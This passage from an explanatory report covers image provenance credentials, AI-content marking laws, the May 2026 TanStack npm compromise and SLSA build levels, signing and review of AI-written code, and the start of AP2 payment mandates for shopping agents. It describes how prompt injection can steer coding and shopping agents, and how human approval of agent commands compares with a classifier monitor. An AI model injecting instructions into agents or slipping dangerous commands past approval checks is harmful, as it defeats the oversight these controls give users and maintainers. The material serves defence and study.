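The platforms look for different markers, which is part of the problem. In its discussion of the March audit, IPTC notes that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they don't read the plain metadata that Meta uses. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA data but not Google's, although both follow the same standard. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, after both audits.

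If a platform shows a label but deletes the credential, viewers have to trust the platform, because they can no longer check who signed the file or what happened to it later.

### Why a missing credential proves nothing

An image without a credential may be a photo from a camera that doesn't sign its images, an AI image from a program that doesn't sign them, or an AI image that lost its credential on a platform or through "Save as". Free websites also remove C2PA data on request.

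A viewer learns almost nothing about whether a picture is AI-generated from a missing credential, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 pictures are on a social platform, of which 50 are AI images and 50 are photos from cameras that do not sign. The generators signed 40 of the AI images, but only one credential in 20 survived the upload, so 2 AI images have a credential and 48 do not. Of the 98 pictures without a credential, 49 percent are AI images, compared with 50 percent of all the pictures.

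If all 40 credentials had survived, only 10 of the 60 unsigned pictures, or 17 percent, would be AI images. A missing credential would then be useful evidence, though not proof, that a picture wasn't made by AI. This depends on platforms keeping the credentials and on most generators signing their images, and people who want to deceive will choose a generator that doesn't sign.

### Recovering a lost credential

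C2PA's remedy for lost metadata is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and find it using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. An invisible watermark is a pattern that software hides in the pixels, and it can contain a reference number for the manifest. A fingerprint is a value that software computes from the visible content, so that near-identical pictures get the same or similar values. Unlike a SHA-256 hash, a good fingerprint hardly changes when someone resizes the picture. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls the combination of signed metadata with these techniques "Durable Content Credentials".

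For the cover picture, recovery would work as follows:

1. The image generator embeds a watermark and stores its manifest in a repository.
2. A platform removes the metadata from an uploaded copy.
3. A reader's browser extension finds the watermark and sends the reference number to the repository.
4. The repository returns the manifest, and the extension checks its signature.

According to Digimarc's *C2PA 2.1*, an earlier version of the standard added three features for this purpose: an assertion that describes the watermark, an official list of watermarking methods and a common web interface for fetching manifests. Digimarc sells watermarking technology. It and Adobe, which uses a different watermark, have demonstrated a single browser extension that reads both watermarks and fetches the matching credential, as described in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for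 interoperable and durable Content Credentials*.

A recovered credential is weaker evidence than one that arrived with the file. The platform has usually compressed the picture again, so the hard binding fails and only the watermark or fingerprint links the picture to the credential. C2PA calls this a soft binding and forbids its use as a hard one. If somebody changes one digit on a sign in the picture, the fingerprint may stay almost the same and lead to the credential of the unaltered version. An attacker who managed to copy a watermark into another picture could likewise link that picture to the original's credential. Comparing the picture with the thumbnail in the manifest can help reveal such mismatches, though the thumbnail may be too small to show a changed digit.

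The method also fails if the repository shuts down or if the generator never embedded a watermark. Someone who runs an open image model on their own computer can usually skip the watermarking step.

### The marking duties in the EU and California

Since August 2026, both the EU and California have required providers to mark AI-generated media. In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format as artificially generated or manipulated. The amended law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Under the amended law, systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 must comply from that day, while those already on the market have until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green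 light* (2026).

The amendment did not change the timetable for Article 50's other transparency duties. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?* adds that providers don't have to label content from before 2 August 2026.

A voluntary EU code of practice describes how providers can meet the marking duty. The European Commission's AI Office released the final version on 10 June 2026, according to CrawlQ (2026), a software vendor that cites the law firm Jones Day. The chairs of the group that negotiated the marking rules said that California's law had helped them define the rules and that the two are aligned. They are quoted in EIN Presswire's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release promoting the Californian law.

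California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later postponed its start to 2 August 2026 (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*). A further amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains the main changes. The law previously applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, and now applies to any provider whose generative system is publicly accessible in California. Systems that mainly serve as assistive technology are exempt until 2029. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still include a hidden one.

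| | EU, Article 50(2) | California, after SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Media | Audio, images, video and text | Images, video and audio |
| Content of the mark | That a system generated or manipulated the content | Provider, system name and version, date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content |
| Start | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | 2 August 2026, with the amended rules from 30 September 2026 |

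The Californian list includes the system's version, which C2PA leaves optional. A provider can put the details in the file or link to a permanent web page that has them. To the extent technically feasible, the mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Metadata that disappears with "Save as" would hardly meet this standard on its own, so providers have a strong reason to add a watermark. Providers must also offer a free tool that lets users check whether the provider's system made or altered a file. A system that only crops, resizes or recolours a picture doesn't have to mark it.

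California has also addressed the loss of metadata on platforms. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data that follows common standards and show it to users. According to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), they must also let users view or download the data instead of removing it. Requirements for makers of cameras and other recording devices begin in 2028. Repeating The Washington Post's test in 2027 would show whether the platforms comply.

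### Privacy objections

Signed media can expose the people who make it. C2PA's example of a signed photograph includes camera details and the GPS location. A reliable record of the place, time and device may endanger someone who films police violence. Platforms that remove all metadata protect such users, and a rule against removing it would take away that protection.

According to the C2PA standard, most of this information is optional. C2PA strongly encourages software makers to let creators decide which provenance data to include, but does not require it, so a camera maker could still record the location by default. The signing certificate belongs to the maker of the hardware or software, and a person's name appears only if someone adds it. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* defines a signed statement for this purpose that is independent of the main signature.

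C2PA also allows redaction, the removal of an assertion from an earlier manifest. A newspaper could delete the photographer's location before publication, and would then have to declare the removal in its own claim. The hash of the deleted assertion stays in the photographer's claim, so someone might try to guess the location by hashing every town in the region. Software can prevent this by adding 16 or 32 random bytes to the assertion before hashing it, because anyone with only the redacted file would have to guess those bytes too.

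Redacting a file does not remove information from copies that other people already have. A California Legislature analysis of SB 1000 describes a notice for users who want a verification tool to display their personal information. The notice must warn them that once they export a file with this information in its provenance data, they cannot retract it from copies in circulation.

When a browser extension queries a repository to recover a picture's lost credentials, the repository's operator may learn which pictures the reader is looking at. C2PA's design goals include control over such data, but whether the operator keeps a record of the requests depends on the service.

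Another objection is that newsrooms that come to expect credentials may doubt a genuine video from a witness who has an old phone or who removed the metadata for safety. C2PA's rule against judging provenance data applies only to its own specifications, so each newsroom has to decide how to treat an unsigned video.

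## Valid signatures on malicious packages: the TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a collection of open-source libraries for web applications. The signatures on these versions were valid, like the one that Nikon's camera put on a picture it had not taken. The malware then spread to other publishers' packages, including the libraries that developers use to call Mistral AI's models.

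### Build provenance and its levels

Anyone can read an open-source project's code, but most users install a finished package from a registry such as npm. A build is the automated process that turns the code into the package, and an attacker who interferes with it can change the package without touching the code. Build provenance is a record of where a package came from and which steps produced it. The usual format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing builds. It is an in-toto statement, like the manifest of a signed model. SLSA defines these main fields:

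- The subject is the package's name and hash.
- The external parameters are settings from outside the build platform. On GitHub they include the source repository, the branch and the workflow, which is a file of steps that GitHub runs to test, build and publish the software.
- The resolved dependencies are the files that the build fetched, including the exact commit of the source code.
- The builder ID identifies the build platform, and with it all the people, software and hardware that the verifier trusts to run the build and record it correctly.
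- The metadata can include a run number and the start and end times.

As with a signed model, a verifier checks the signature and the hash, and also compares the repository and builder with the ones she expects. The comparison exposes an impostor package, because its author cannot obtain an attestation from the real project's repository.

How far she can rely on the fields depends on the build platform. SLSA's *Build* describes three levels:

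| Level | What the platform has to do | Tampering it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce provenance, which may be unsigned | None, but it helps to catch mistakes |
| 2 | Run the build on a hosted service that signs the provenance | Changes after the build |
| 3 | Also isolate builds from one another and from the signing secrets | Changes during the build |

At SLSA Level 3, a build must not be able to read the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs the provenance. It must not influence another build running at the same time, or the environment of a later one. It must not put false entries into a cache of files that another build reuses to save time. The platform must not open any service through which outsiders could influence a build, unless the provenance records that influence. These rules apply even to builds within the same project.

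The specification also limits Level 3 to ensuring that "a well-intentioned build runs securely". If a project's maintainers merge malicious code and build it on a Level 3 platform, the package gets a correct Level 3 attestation.

### Eighty-four versions in six minutes

When a maintainer merges a change into TanStack's main branch, GitHub automatically starts the release workflow, which runs the tests and publishes the packages if they pass. The workflow authenticates to npm with a short-lived token from GitHub, so the project doesn't have to store a password. Sigstore also issues the signature to the workflow's identity.

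Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote a postmortem on the day of the attack, and traeai's *Postmortem* is a full copy. The attackers had managed to run their own code inside the release workflow, where it could use the workflow's identity. Linsley gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:15:44 | A merged fix starts the first run of the release workflow |
| 19:16:22 | Another merged fix starts the second run |
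| 19:20:39 | npm receives the first malicious versions |
| 19:20:47 | The first run ends with the status "failure" |
| 19:26:14 | npm receives a second malicious version of each package |
| 19:26:20 | The second run ends with the status "failure" |

The tests failed in both runs, so GitHub skipped the workflow's publishing step. The malicious code sent its packages to npm directly, from inside the running workflow. The attackers did not need a maintainer's npm password, and they did not change the workflow file.

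Published counts of the damage differ because some cover only TanStack and the larger ones cover the whole campaign. TanStack had 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages. These figures appear in the project's security advisory (OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx*, 2026), in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, and in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware spread to other packages by searching each machine for credentials and using them to publish infected versions. NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026) cites security companies that had counted at least 169 packages and 373 versions across the campaign by 12 May.

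*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) lists 172 compromised packages, and the list was still growing at that point. It includes the 42 from TanStack and four from Mistral AI (three on npm and one on PyPI). Kurmi works for StepSecurity, a company that monitors software builds. The SLSA project's figure of more than 170 is consistent with his list.

The compromise also affected companies that used the packages, including Grafana Labs. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the incident was confined to the company's GitHub environment and that nobody gained unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

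### The dispute over Level 3

Kurmi wrote that the packages had "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations" and called this a first for an npm worm (malware that spreads by itself). Other companies, such as HeroDevs, repeated the claim. SLSA replied in its own analysis that the attestations were cryptographically valid, but that the platform behind them did not meet Level 3 requirements.

An attestation has no field for its SLSA level, although Kurmi's wording treats the level as a property of the attestation. The verifier keeps a list of the signers and builders she trusts, with a level for each, and looks up the builder ID there. If the builder isn't on her list, the package counts as Level 1. The attestation Kurmi published has the builder ID of GitHub's ordinary hosted machines. SLSA's specification gives an example of a GitHub-based Level 3 builder with a different ID, which belongs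 to a shared workflow that individual projects do not write themselves.

SLSA rates npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. A verifier who had that rating in her list and required Level 3 would have rejected all 84 malicious versions. She would also have rejected TanStack's genuine releases if they came from the same builder.

According to SLSA's analysis, the attack broke three of its isolation rules: one build put false entries into a cache that another build used, one build influenced the environment of a later one, and code inside a build reached the signing identity. Breaking any one of these rules out Level 3. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its argument relies on published rules and on facts that TanStack's postmortem confirms. Later in his article, Kurmi himself writes that infected packages "appear to have" Level 3 provenance, which is closer to the definition.

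The confusion extends beyond this incident. The conference talk *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* claims that "Most teams say 'SLSA' when they mean Level 2". The attestations on the malicious packages would have satisfied a buyer who asks suppliers for "SLSA provenance" without naming a level or a builder.

### True fields, false conclusion

Kurmi prints most of the attestation from one malicious package. Together with the subject, which every SLSA attestation must have, it contains the following:

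| Field | Value | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the package | Yes, it matched the malicious package |
| Repository | TanStack/router | Yes, the workflow belonged to this repository |
| Branch | main | Yes, a maintainer had just merged a fix into it |
| Workflow | release.yml | Yes, TanStack's unmodified workflow was running |
| Builder | GitHub-hosted machine | Yes |
| Run | 25691781302 | Yes, this was the run that failed at 19:26:20 |

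A user can correctly conclude from these fields that a run of TanStack's release workflow produced the package. But most users want to know whether the maintainers meant to release it. The maintainers had not meant to. They had merged two harmless fixes, and the malicious code used the resulting workflow runs to publish the package.

The reasoning fails before it reaches the maintainers' intentions. SLSA defines provenance as an attestation that a platform produced a package by executing the build definition, here release.yml on the main branch. Executing that definition as written would not have produced this package, because GitHub had skipped the publishing step and the malware was not in TanStack's source code. The attestation could still contain the right hash because SLSA lets the build itself supply the subject, even at Level 3. So "built by this workflow" was true only in the sense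 that the package was uploaded from GitHub's machine while the workflow was running.

A Level 3 platform would make the wider sense much more reliable, since no other build could interfere, but it would still not establish that a maintainer wanted the release. This is why the quarterly report's record has separate fields for the server's signature and Ruth Hallam's signature. TanStack's packages had an equivalent of the server's signature but not of Hallam's. Linsley lists among the project's weaknesses that nobody reviews individual releases once a workflow has permission to publish on npm.

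The attackers did use a false name in one place: the unsigned author field of their commit, which listed "claude" with an invented email address. Linsley notes that the commit did not come from Anthropic's Claude.

### How outsiders noticed the release

The first warnings came from people and programs that looked inside the packages. Kurmi says that StepSecurity's automated scanner detected the attack. He compares a clean version of one package with an infected one:

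| | Clean version | Infected version |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 101 | 124 |
| Unpacked size | 867,818 bytes | 3,209,621 bytes |
| Publisher | TanStack's release workflow | TanStack's release workflow |

The infected version was 3.7 times as large, but a program that compared only the publisher would have found no difference.

It is unclear who noticed the attack first. Linsley credits Kurmi in his summary, but in his timeline he credits a researcher with the username carlini, who posted a public report at about 19:50. Linsley puts the delay before detection at 20 minutes, but by his timeline the report came about 29 minutes after the first malicious versions were published and 24 minutes after the last. TanStack had no alert for its own releases and learned of the attack from these outsiders.

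Linsley's account of the detection and clean-up does not mention Sigstore's public log. A program that watched the log for unfamiliar signers would have found nothing wrong, because the signer was TanStack's usual workflow. A maintainer notified of each new entry might have wondered why dozens of packages had appeared during failed runs, but npm could send the same notifications without a public log.

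The attestations were more useful afterwards. Each contains a run number, which investigators can look up on GitHub to find the failed run that the release came from.

Sigstore's signing keys are single-use, so TanStack had no stolen key to revoke, and an append-only log keeps its entries. The signatures on the malicious packages therefore remain valid, and users need a separate list of versions to avoid. At about 21:00 TanStack finished scanning all 295 of its packages and began to mark the 84 malicious versions as deprecated, which shows a warning but still allows installation. npm doesn't let publishers remove a package that others depend on, so npm's staff had to remove most of the versions. This added hours in which people could still install the malware.

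### Controls that would have changed the outcome

TanStack could have required a maintainer to approve each release. npm would have to enforce this rule by refusing any package without a maintainer's signature over its hash, made with a key that the build cannot reach. An approval step inside the workflow would not have been enough, because the malicious code bypassed the workflow's publishing step and could have bypassed an approval step too. A maintainer asked to sign 84 packages from two failed runs would probably have refused.

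She might have signed if the tests had passed and she had been expecting a release, since few people unpack a package before approving it. Linsley considers it lucky that the malware broke the tests, and thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

Users could have protected themselves by installing only versions that were at least a day old. The first public report appeared within half an hour and TanStack had the full list after an hour and 40 minutes, so these users would have had a warning long before their software could install the malicious versions. However, waiting a day also delays urgent security fixes, and it works only if somebody else inspects new packages in the meantime.

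Pinned hashes offer similar protection, because a project that had pinned the hashes of older TanStack packages would have rejected the new versions until somebody updated the pins. The security advisory recommends pinning a version published before 19:00 UTC on 11 May.

An isolated build platform would have blocked this attack, since the attackers' code could not have passed from one build to the next. To reach SLSA Level 3 on GitHub, projects currently call a shared workflow instead of writing their own. Users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow, as SLSA acknowledges, but this is fewer people than the developers of every project. Level 3 also doesn't protect against a malicious insider at the build platform.

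TanStack took smaller steps. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, it switched off its build caches, pinned the outside components of its workflows to fixed commits, and plans an automatic security check for proposed changes. Without shared caches, the attackers could not use the same route again. But Level 3 also requires that code running inside a build cannot reach the signing identity, and switching off the caches does not ensure this on its own.

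Independent rebuilding would have exposed the malicious packages even without a better platform. Someone else builds the package from the same commit on separate machines and compares the result with the one on npm. The rebuilt package would have lacked the malware. The comparison is simple only if a build produces identical bytes every time, and many builds do not.

More checks on the attestation's existing fields would have achieved little, because the repository, workflow and builder were all the expected ones. SLSA's newer rules for source code require a project to record who reviewed each change, but TanStack's merged changes were harmless and would have passed.

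The run's failed status was the one obvious warning sign, and SLSA's analysis notes that standard verification tools ignore it. It estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs could have shortened users' exposure by hours. This seems optimistic, because outsiders raised the alarm within half an hour and most of the remaining delay came from removing the packages. An alert would save more time if npm automatically blocked those packages. Even then, npm would have to wait for each run to finish before checking its status, because the first malicious versions arrived eight seconds before GitHub marked their run as failed.

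## Who signs for code written by AI

Build provenance traces a package back to a commit but doesn't establish who wrote the code in that commit or whether anyone read it. AI agents now write much of the code at some companies. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is Anthropic's own count, and it doesn't show how closely people read the code before merging it.

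### What a signed commit covers

Git names everything it stores, including files, folder listings and commits, by its hash. A folder listing, called a tree, gives the name and hash of every file and subfolder in the folder. A commit contains the hash of the top folder's tree, the hash of the previous commit, the names of an author and a committer with a date for each, and a message. The commit's own hash covers all of this, much like the root of a Merkle tree.

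To sign a commit, Git signs the commit's text with the developer's key and stores the signature inside the commit. The commit's hash then covers the signature, so anyone who removes a signature or adds one later creates a different commit. Because each commit includes the hash of the one before it, the signature also covers the entire earlier history, although the signer may have read only the latest change.

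The signature doesn't cover anything outside the commit. A branch name is a pointer to a commit, so someone with write access can move a signed commit from a test branch to the main branch, and its signature stays valid. The signature also doesn't cover review comments, test results or an AI agent's instructions, unless someone copies them into the commit message or a committed file.

### One change and four roles

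Suppose that the company in the running example uses a small program to add up the sales figures for its quarterly report. A developer, Erik Sandler, tells a coding agent to subtract returned goods from the total. The agent makes three commits and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add a change to the main branch. Marta Quist looks at the change on the hosting service's website and clicks "Approve" and then "Merge". The service combines the three commits into a single new one, known as a squash merge, and signs it with its own key, as GitHub does for merges on its website. In simplified form, with invented values, the result is:

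```
tree       8d20c6f1
parent     41b7e93a
author     Coding Agent <agent@example.com>       29 September 2026, 16:40 UTC
committer  Hosting Service <noreply@example.net>  29 September 2026, 16:40 UTC
signature  made with the hosting service's key

Subtract returned goods from the sales total
```

Four roles are easy to confuse here:

| Role | Who has it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Author, who wrote the change | The coding agent | A line of text that anyone can fill in |
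| Committer, who created this commit | The hosting service | A line of text, which the signature supports |
| Key holder, who signed | The hosting service | The signature, which anyone can check |
| Reviewer, who accepted the change | Marta Quist | None in the commit, only an entry in the service's database |

The website correctly marks the commit as verified, since the service created it, but the mark doesn't mean that a person vouched for the code. Quist's name isn't in the commit, and the service could delete her approval from its database without changing any hash. Sandler, who asked for the change, has none of the four roles.

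Quist could leave better evidence by signing a statement with her own approval key. The statement should contain the tree hash, which stays the same after the squash merge as long as nobody else has changed the main branch in the meantime. The hash of the agent's last commit would be less useful, because the squash merge replaces that commit and a verifier wouldn't find it on the main branch. Like the approval of a policy file, the statement should also name where it applies, here the repository and the branch.

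### The Linux kernel's sign-off line

The Linux kernel project requires a named person to sign off on every change. The contributor ends the commit message with "Signed-off-by:" followed by a name and an email address. The contributor thereby certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel documentation, states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, ensure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it.

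The `Signed-off-by` line is a legal statement, not a cryptographic signature. The two are easy to confuse because `git commit -s` adds the line, while `git commit -S` signs the commit with a key. Anyone can type the line, so if an agent broke the rule and entered its user's name, the text would be the same as if the user had entered it. The project relies on contributors' honesty and on their reputation with the maintainers who accept their work.

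Kernel developers send most changes, which they call patches, by email. A maintainer who applies a patch creates a new commit with a new hash, and any signature on the contributor's own commit is lost. The sign-off line survives because it is part of the commit message. Each maintainer who passes the patch on adds another sign-off, which produces a chain of names.

Until October 2026 the project also asked contributors to name AI help in a separate tag. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the rule came out with Linux 7.0, and that its author, Sasha Levin, had promised to write it down without committing to enforce it. The original example was:

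```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The Assisted-by tag names the AI tool, the model version and two programs for analysing code. In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement to include it. According to Pinchart (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation*, a reply on the kernel mailing list, Layton argued that not everyone followed the requirement, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the same discussion that he wanted to know whether a contributor had used a language model, and that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas. The project first shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, mentions that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before applying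 patches.

On 8 October the kernel's annual meeting of maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and the current document no longer mentions it. In the next kernel release, 1,884 of 18,533 changes, or about 10 percent, carried the tag, according to a count by the news site LWN cited in Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). One maintainer guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors now use language models. If the same share applied to the changes themselves, 89 percent of those without a tag would have involved a model. A missing tag, like a missing credential on an image, would then be weak evidence that no AI was used.

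The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* say contributors should still disclose which tools they used, with what prompts, for which parts, and how they tested the result. They can put this in the commit message or the cover letter, an email that introduces a series of patches. Participants at the October meeting favoured the cover letter. Git doesn't store cover letters, so the commit's hash doesn't cover a disclosure made only there, and a later reader has to find it in the mailing list's archive.

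Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the decision by saying that contributors have to understand their code, whichever tools they use. Neither a tag nor a signature can show that they do. Maintainers can test this by asking questions, and the guidelines allow them to reject a patch without detailed review if the contributor can't defend it.

### Disclosure files and two-person review

The Python library txaio keeps AI disclosures in its repository. Its *AI Disclosure Process* requires every pull request to include an extra file in which contributors tick a box to show whether they used AI tools and confirm that they have read the project's AI policy. Contributors must sign all commits, and only humans who log in with two-factor authentication may merge. The project recommends keeping the signing key on a hardware device but doesn't require it.

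An automatic check blocks the pull request if the file is missing, its name doesn't match the branch, the date is wrong or the contributor hasn't ticked exactly one of the two AI options. It can't test whether the answer is true. The template comes with the box for "I did **not** use AI-assisted tools" already ticked, so a contributor who copies it without thinking signs a declaration that may be false. The signed declaration, which the project calls hard evidence, is hard evidence only that someone with the contributor's key made it. That is useful in a later copyright dispute, for example. The project also has to avoid squash merges to keep contributors' signatures on its main branch.

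Invariant Systems' *AIIR*, a program that produces a hashed receipt for each commit with AI involvement, has the same limit. It relies on declarations such as the kernel's old tag, and its makers state that it doesn't detect undeclared use. For the kernel, it would have covered only the tagged 10 percent.

SLSA has levels for source code as well as for builds, and the source levels cover approval rather than disclosure. At the highest, Level 4, two trusted persons must agree to every change on a protected branch. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must approve the final version, so any edit made during the review must be reviewed again. The hosting platform must also show them clearly what will change.

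Under this definition, the number of humans who must review AI-written code depends on which account uploads it. If the coding agent uploads Sandler's change under its own account, the agent doesn't count as a person, so two humans have to review it. If Sandler uploads the same code under his account, he counts as the first person and Quist as the second, even though Sandler may not have read any of it. The rule was reasonable when the uploader had normally written the code and so knew it, but a company that uses coding agents should probably require a second reviewer in both cases.

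SLSA also lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from the rule. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies, and programs that move code between repositories. The exemption requires that no single person be able to influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent could technically meet this requirement, since Sandler can't alter the agent's program. But he can use a single sentence to influence what the agent writes, and so can the author of a web page that it reads. Exempting a coding agent would therefore defeat the purpose of two-person review.

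From Level 2 upwards, the hosting platform must issue a record of who made each change, when they made it, and which controls the platform enforced. Quist's approval would then be recorded in a lasting attestation instead of a database entry. But the attestation would still be the platform's own record that Quist clicked to approve, and it wouldn't show how carefully Quist reviewed the change.

### Review at twice the volume

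*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happened to this attention at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, an active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 percent of all pull requests to AI.

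Review did not keep up:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, early 2025 = 100 | 100 | 310 |
| People who review, early 2025 = 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

About nine times as many pull requests went without human review in April 2026 as before, because both the total number of pull requests and the unreviewed share had grown. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

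A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, and some evidence is reassuring. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge, so reviewers were not approving them with less scrutiny because AI had written them.

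But reversals are a coarse measure of quality, because they leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The company was also an unusually favourable case, since it had many new repositories and no limit on its spending on AI tools. The measured change in behaviour matters more for the value of an approval. An approval recorded at this company in 2024 was more likely to come with a written comment than one recorded in 2026, although both entries look the same.

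### A dangerous command among the permission prompts

Coding agents also ask for approval while they work, such as before running a command on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

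Anthropic therefore commissioned a controlled experiment. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. They refused about 17 percent of the time early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that checks each action in "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

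This is strong evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly, but it does not measure code review. A reviewer with a pull request sees the whole change and can spend an hour on it, while a permission prompt interrupts other work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with the classifier. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, since it comes from comparing human answers with each other.

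The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts a task, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. Plans come up rarely and concern what the user wants, whereas requests to run commands are frequent and look alike.

### Approvals with a stated scope

One response to these findings is to review some code more carefully than the rest. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review, and to set targets for depth of review as well as for output. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A fixed rule, such as "a person reads every change to the payment code", is harder to get around than a model's estimate of the risk, because an attacker can make a dangerous change look routine.

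Other models can also do part of the reading. According to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), the kernel project runs several leading models on each patch so that comparing their results makes one model's invented findings easier to spot. This helps a maintainer decide where to look. It is less useful if the reviewing model resembles the one that wrote the code, because both may miss the same mistake.

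All of these are sensible ways to use limited attention, but they change what an approval means. A signature over the tree hash alone looks the same whether Quist read the whole change, read one file or trusted a model's summary. She can remove the ambiguity by signing a statement of what she did:

```
{"branch":"main","model_review":"e3970b5d","read":"totals.py","repository":"sales-tools","tree":"8d20c6f1"}
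```

Here "model_review" is the hash of the automated review Quist had in front of her. A verifier can check the hashes but has to take her word for which file she read. She has to explain why she missed any fault that turns up in totals.py, but the record shows that she never claimed to have read the other files.

A stated scope also shows how reviewers divided the work. If Quist reads one half of a large change and a colleague reads the other, the commit has two approvals, but each line has had only one reader. A company that wants two-person review needs the two scopes to overlap wherever a malicious change would do harm.

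If no person reads a change, the approval should not carry a person's name. The automated reviewer can sign with its own key, and a person can sign a rule stating what it may approve, such as spelling corrections in the documentation. Her signature then covers future changes of that kind that she has not seen, much like the spending limit a customer sets for a shopping agent (see "Signed human approval of an agent's purchases"). If the automated reviewer approves a change to the sales total under that rule, an auditor can compare the signed approval with the signed rule and see that the reviewer went beyond what she allowed.

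## Signed human approval of an agent's purchases

A shopping agent places orders for a person, sometimes when that person isn't present. The shop and whoever provides the money both want evidence that the customer agreed to the order. On 16 September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to supply this evidence. AP2 is the most developed scheme so far for using approval keys to record human consent to an AI agent's actions.

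AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what a person allows an agent to do. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires two for each purchase: a Checkout Mandate for the goods, which goes to the shop, and a Payment Mandate for the money, which goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be closed, meaning it names one exact purchase, or open, meaning it sets limits for a purchase the agent still has to find. Articles from 2025 often use the names from the first version of AP2, which had an Intent Mandate for limits, a Cart Mandate for an exact purchase and a Payment Mandate that showed the card network an agent was involved.

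AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, for example on a shop's website, gives it new instructions. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary program code to do all the checking, even at a shop that uses a language model to talk to customers.

### A purchase with the buyer present

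Suppose that Ines Falk asks her agent for two concert tickets and stays at her phone while it looks. With invented names and prices, the purchase in AP2's *Flow Examples* goes like this:

1. The agent puts two tickets at $95 each in a cart. The seller's system signs a checkout, which lists the tickets and the total of $190.
2. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain the hash of the signed checkout, so neither works with a different cart.
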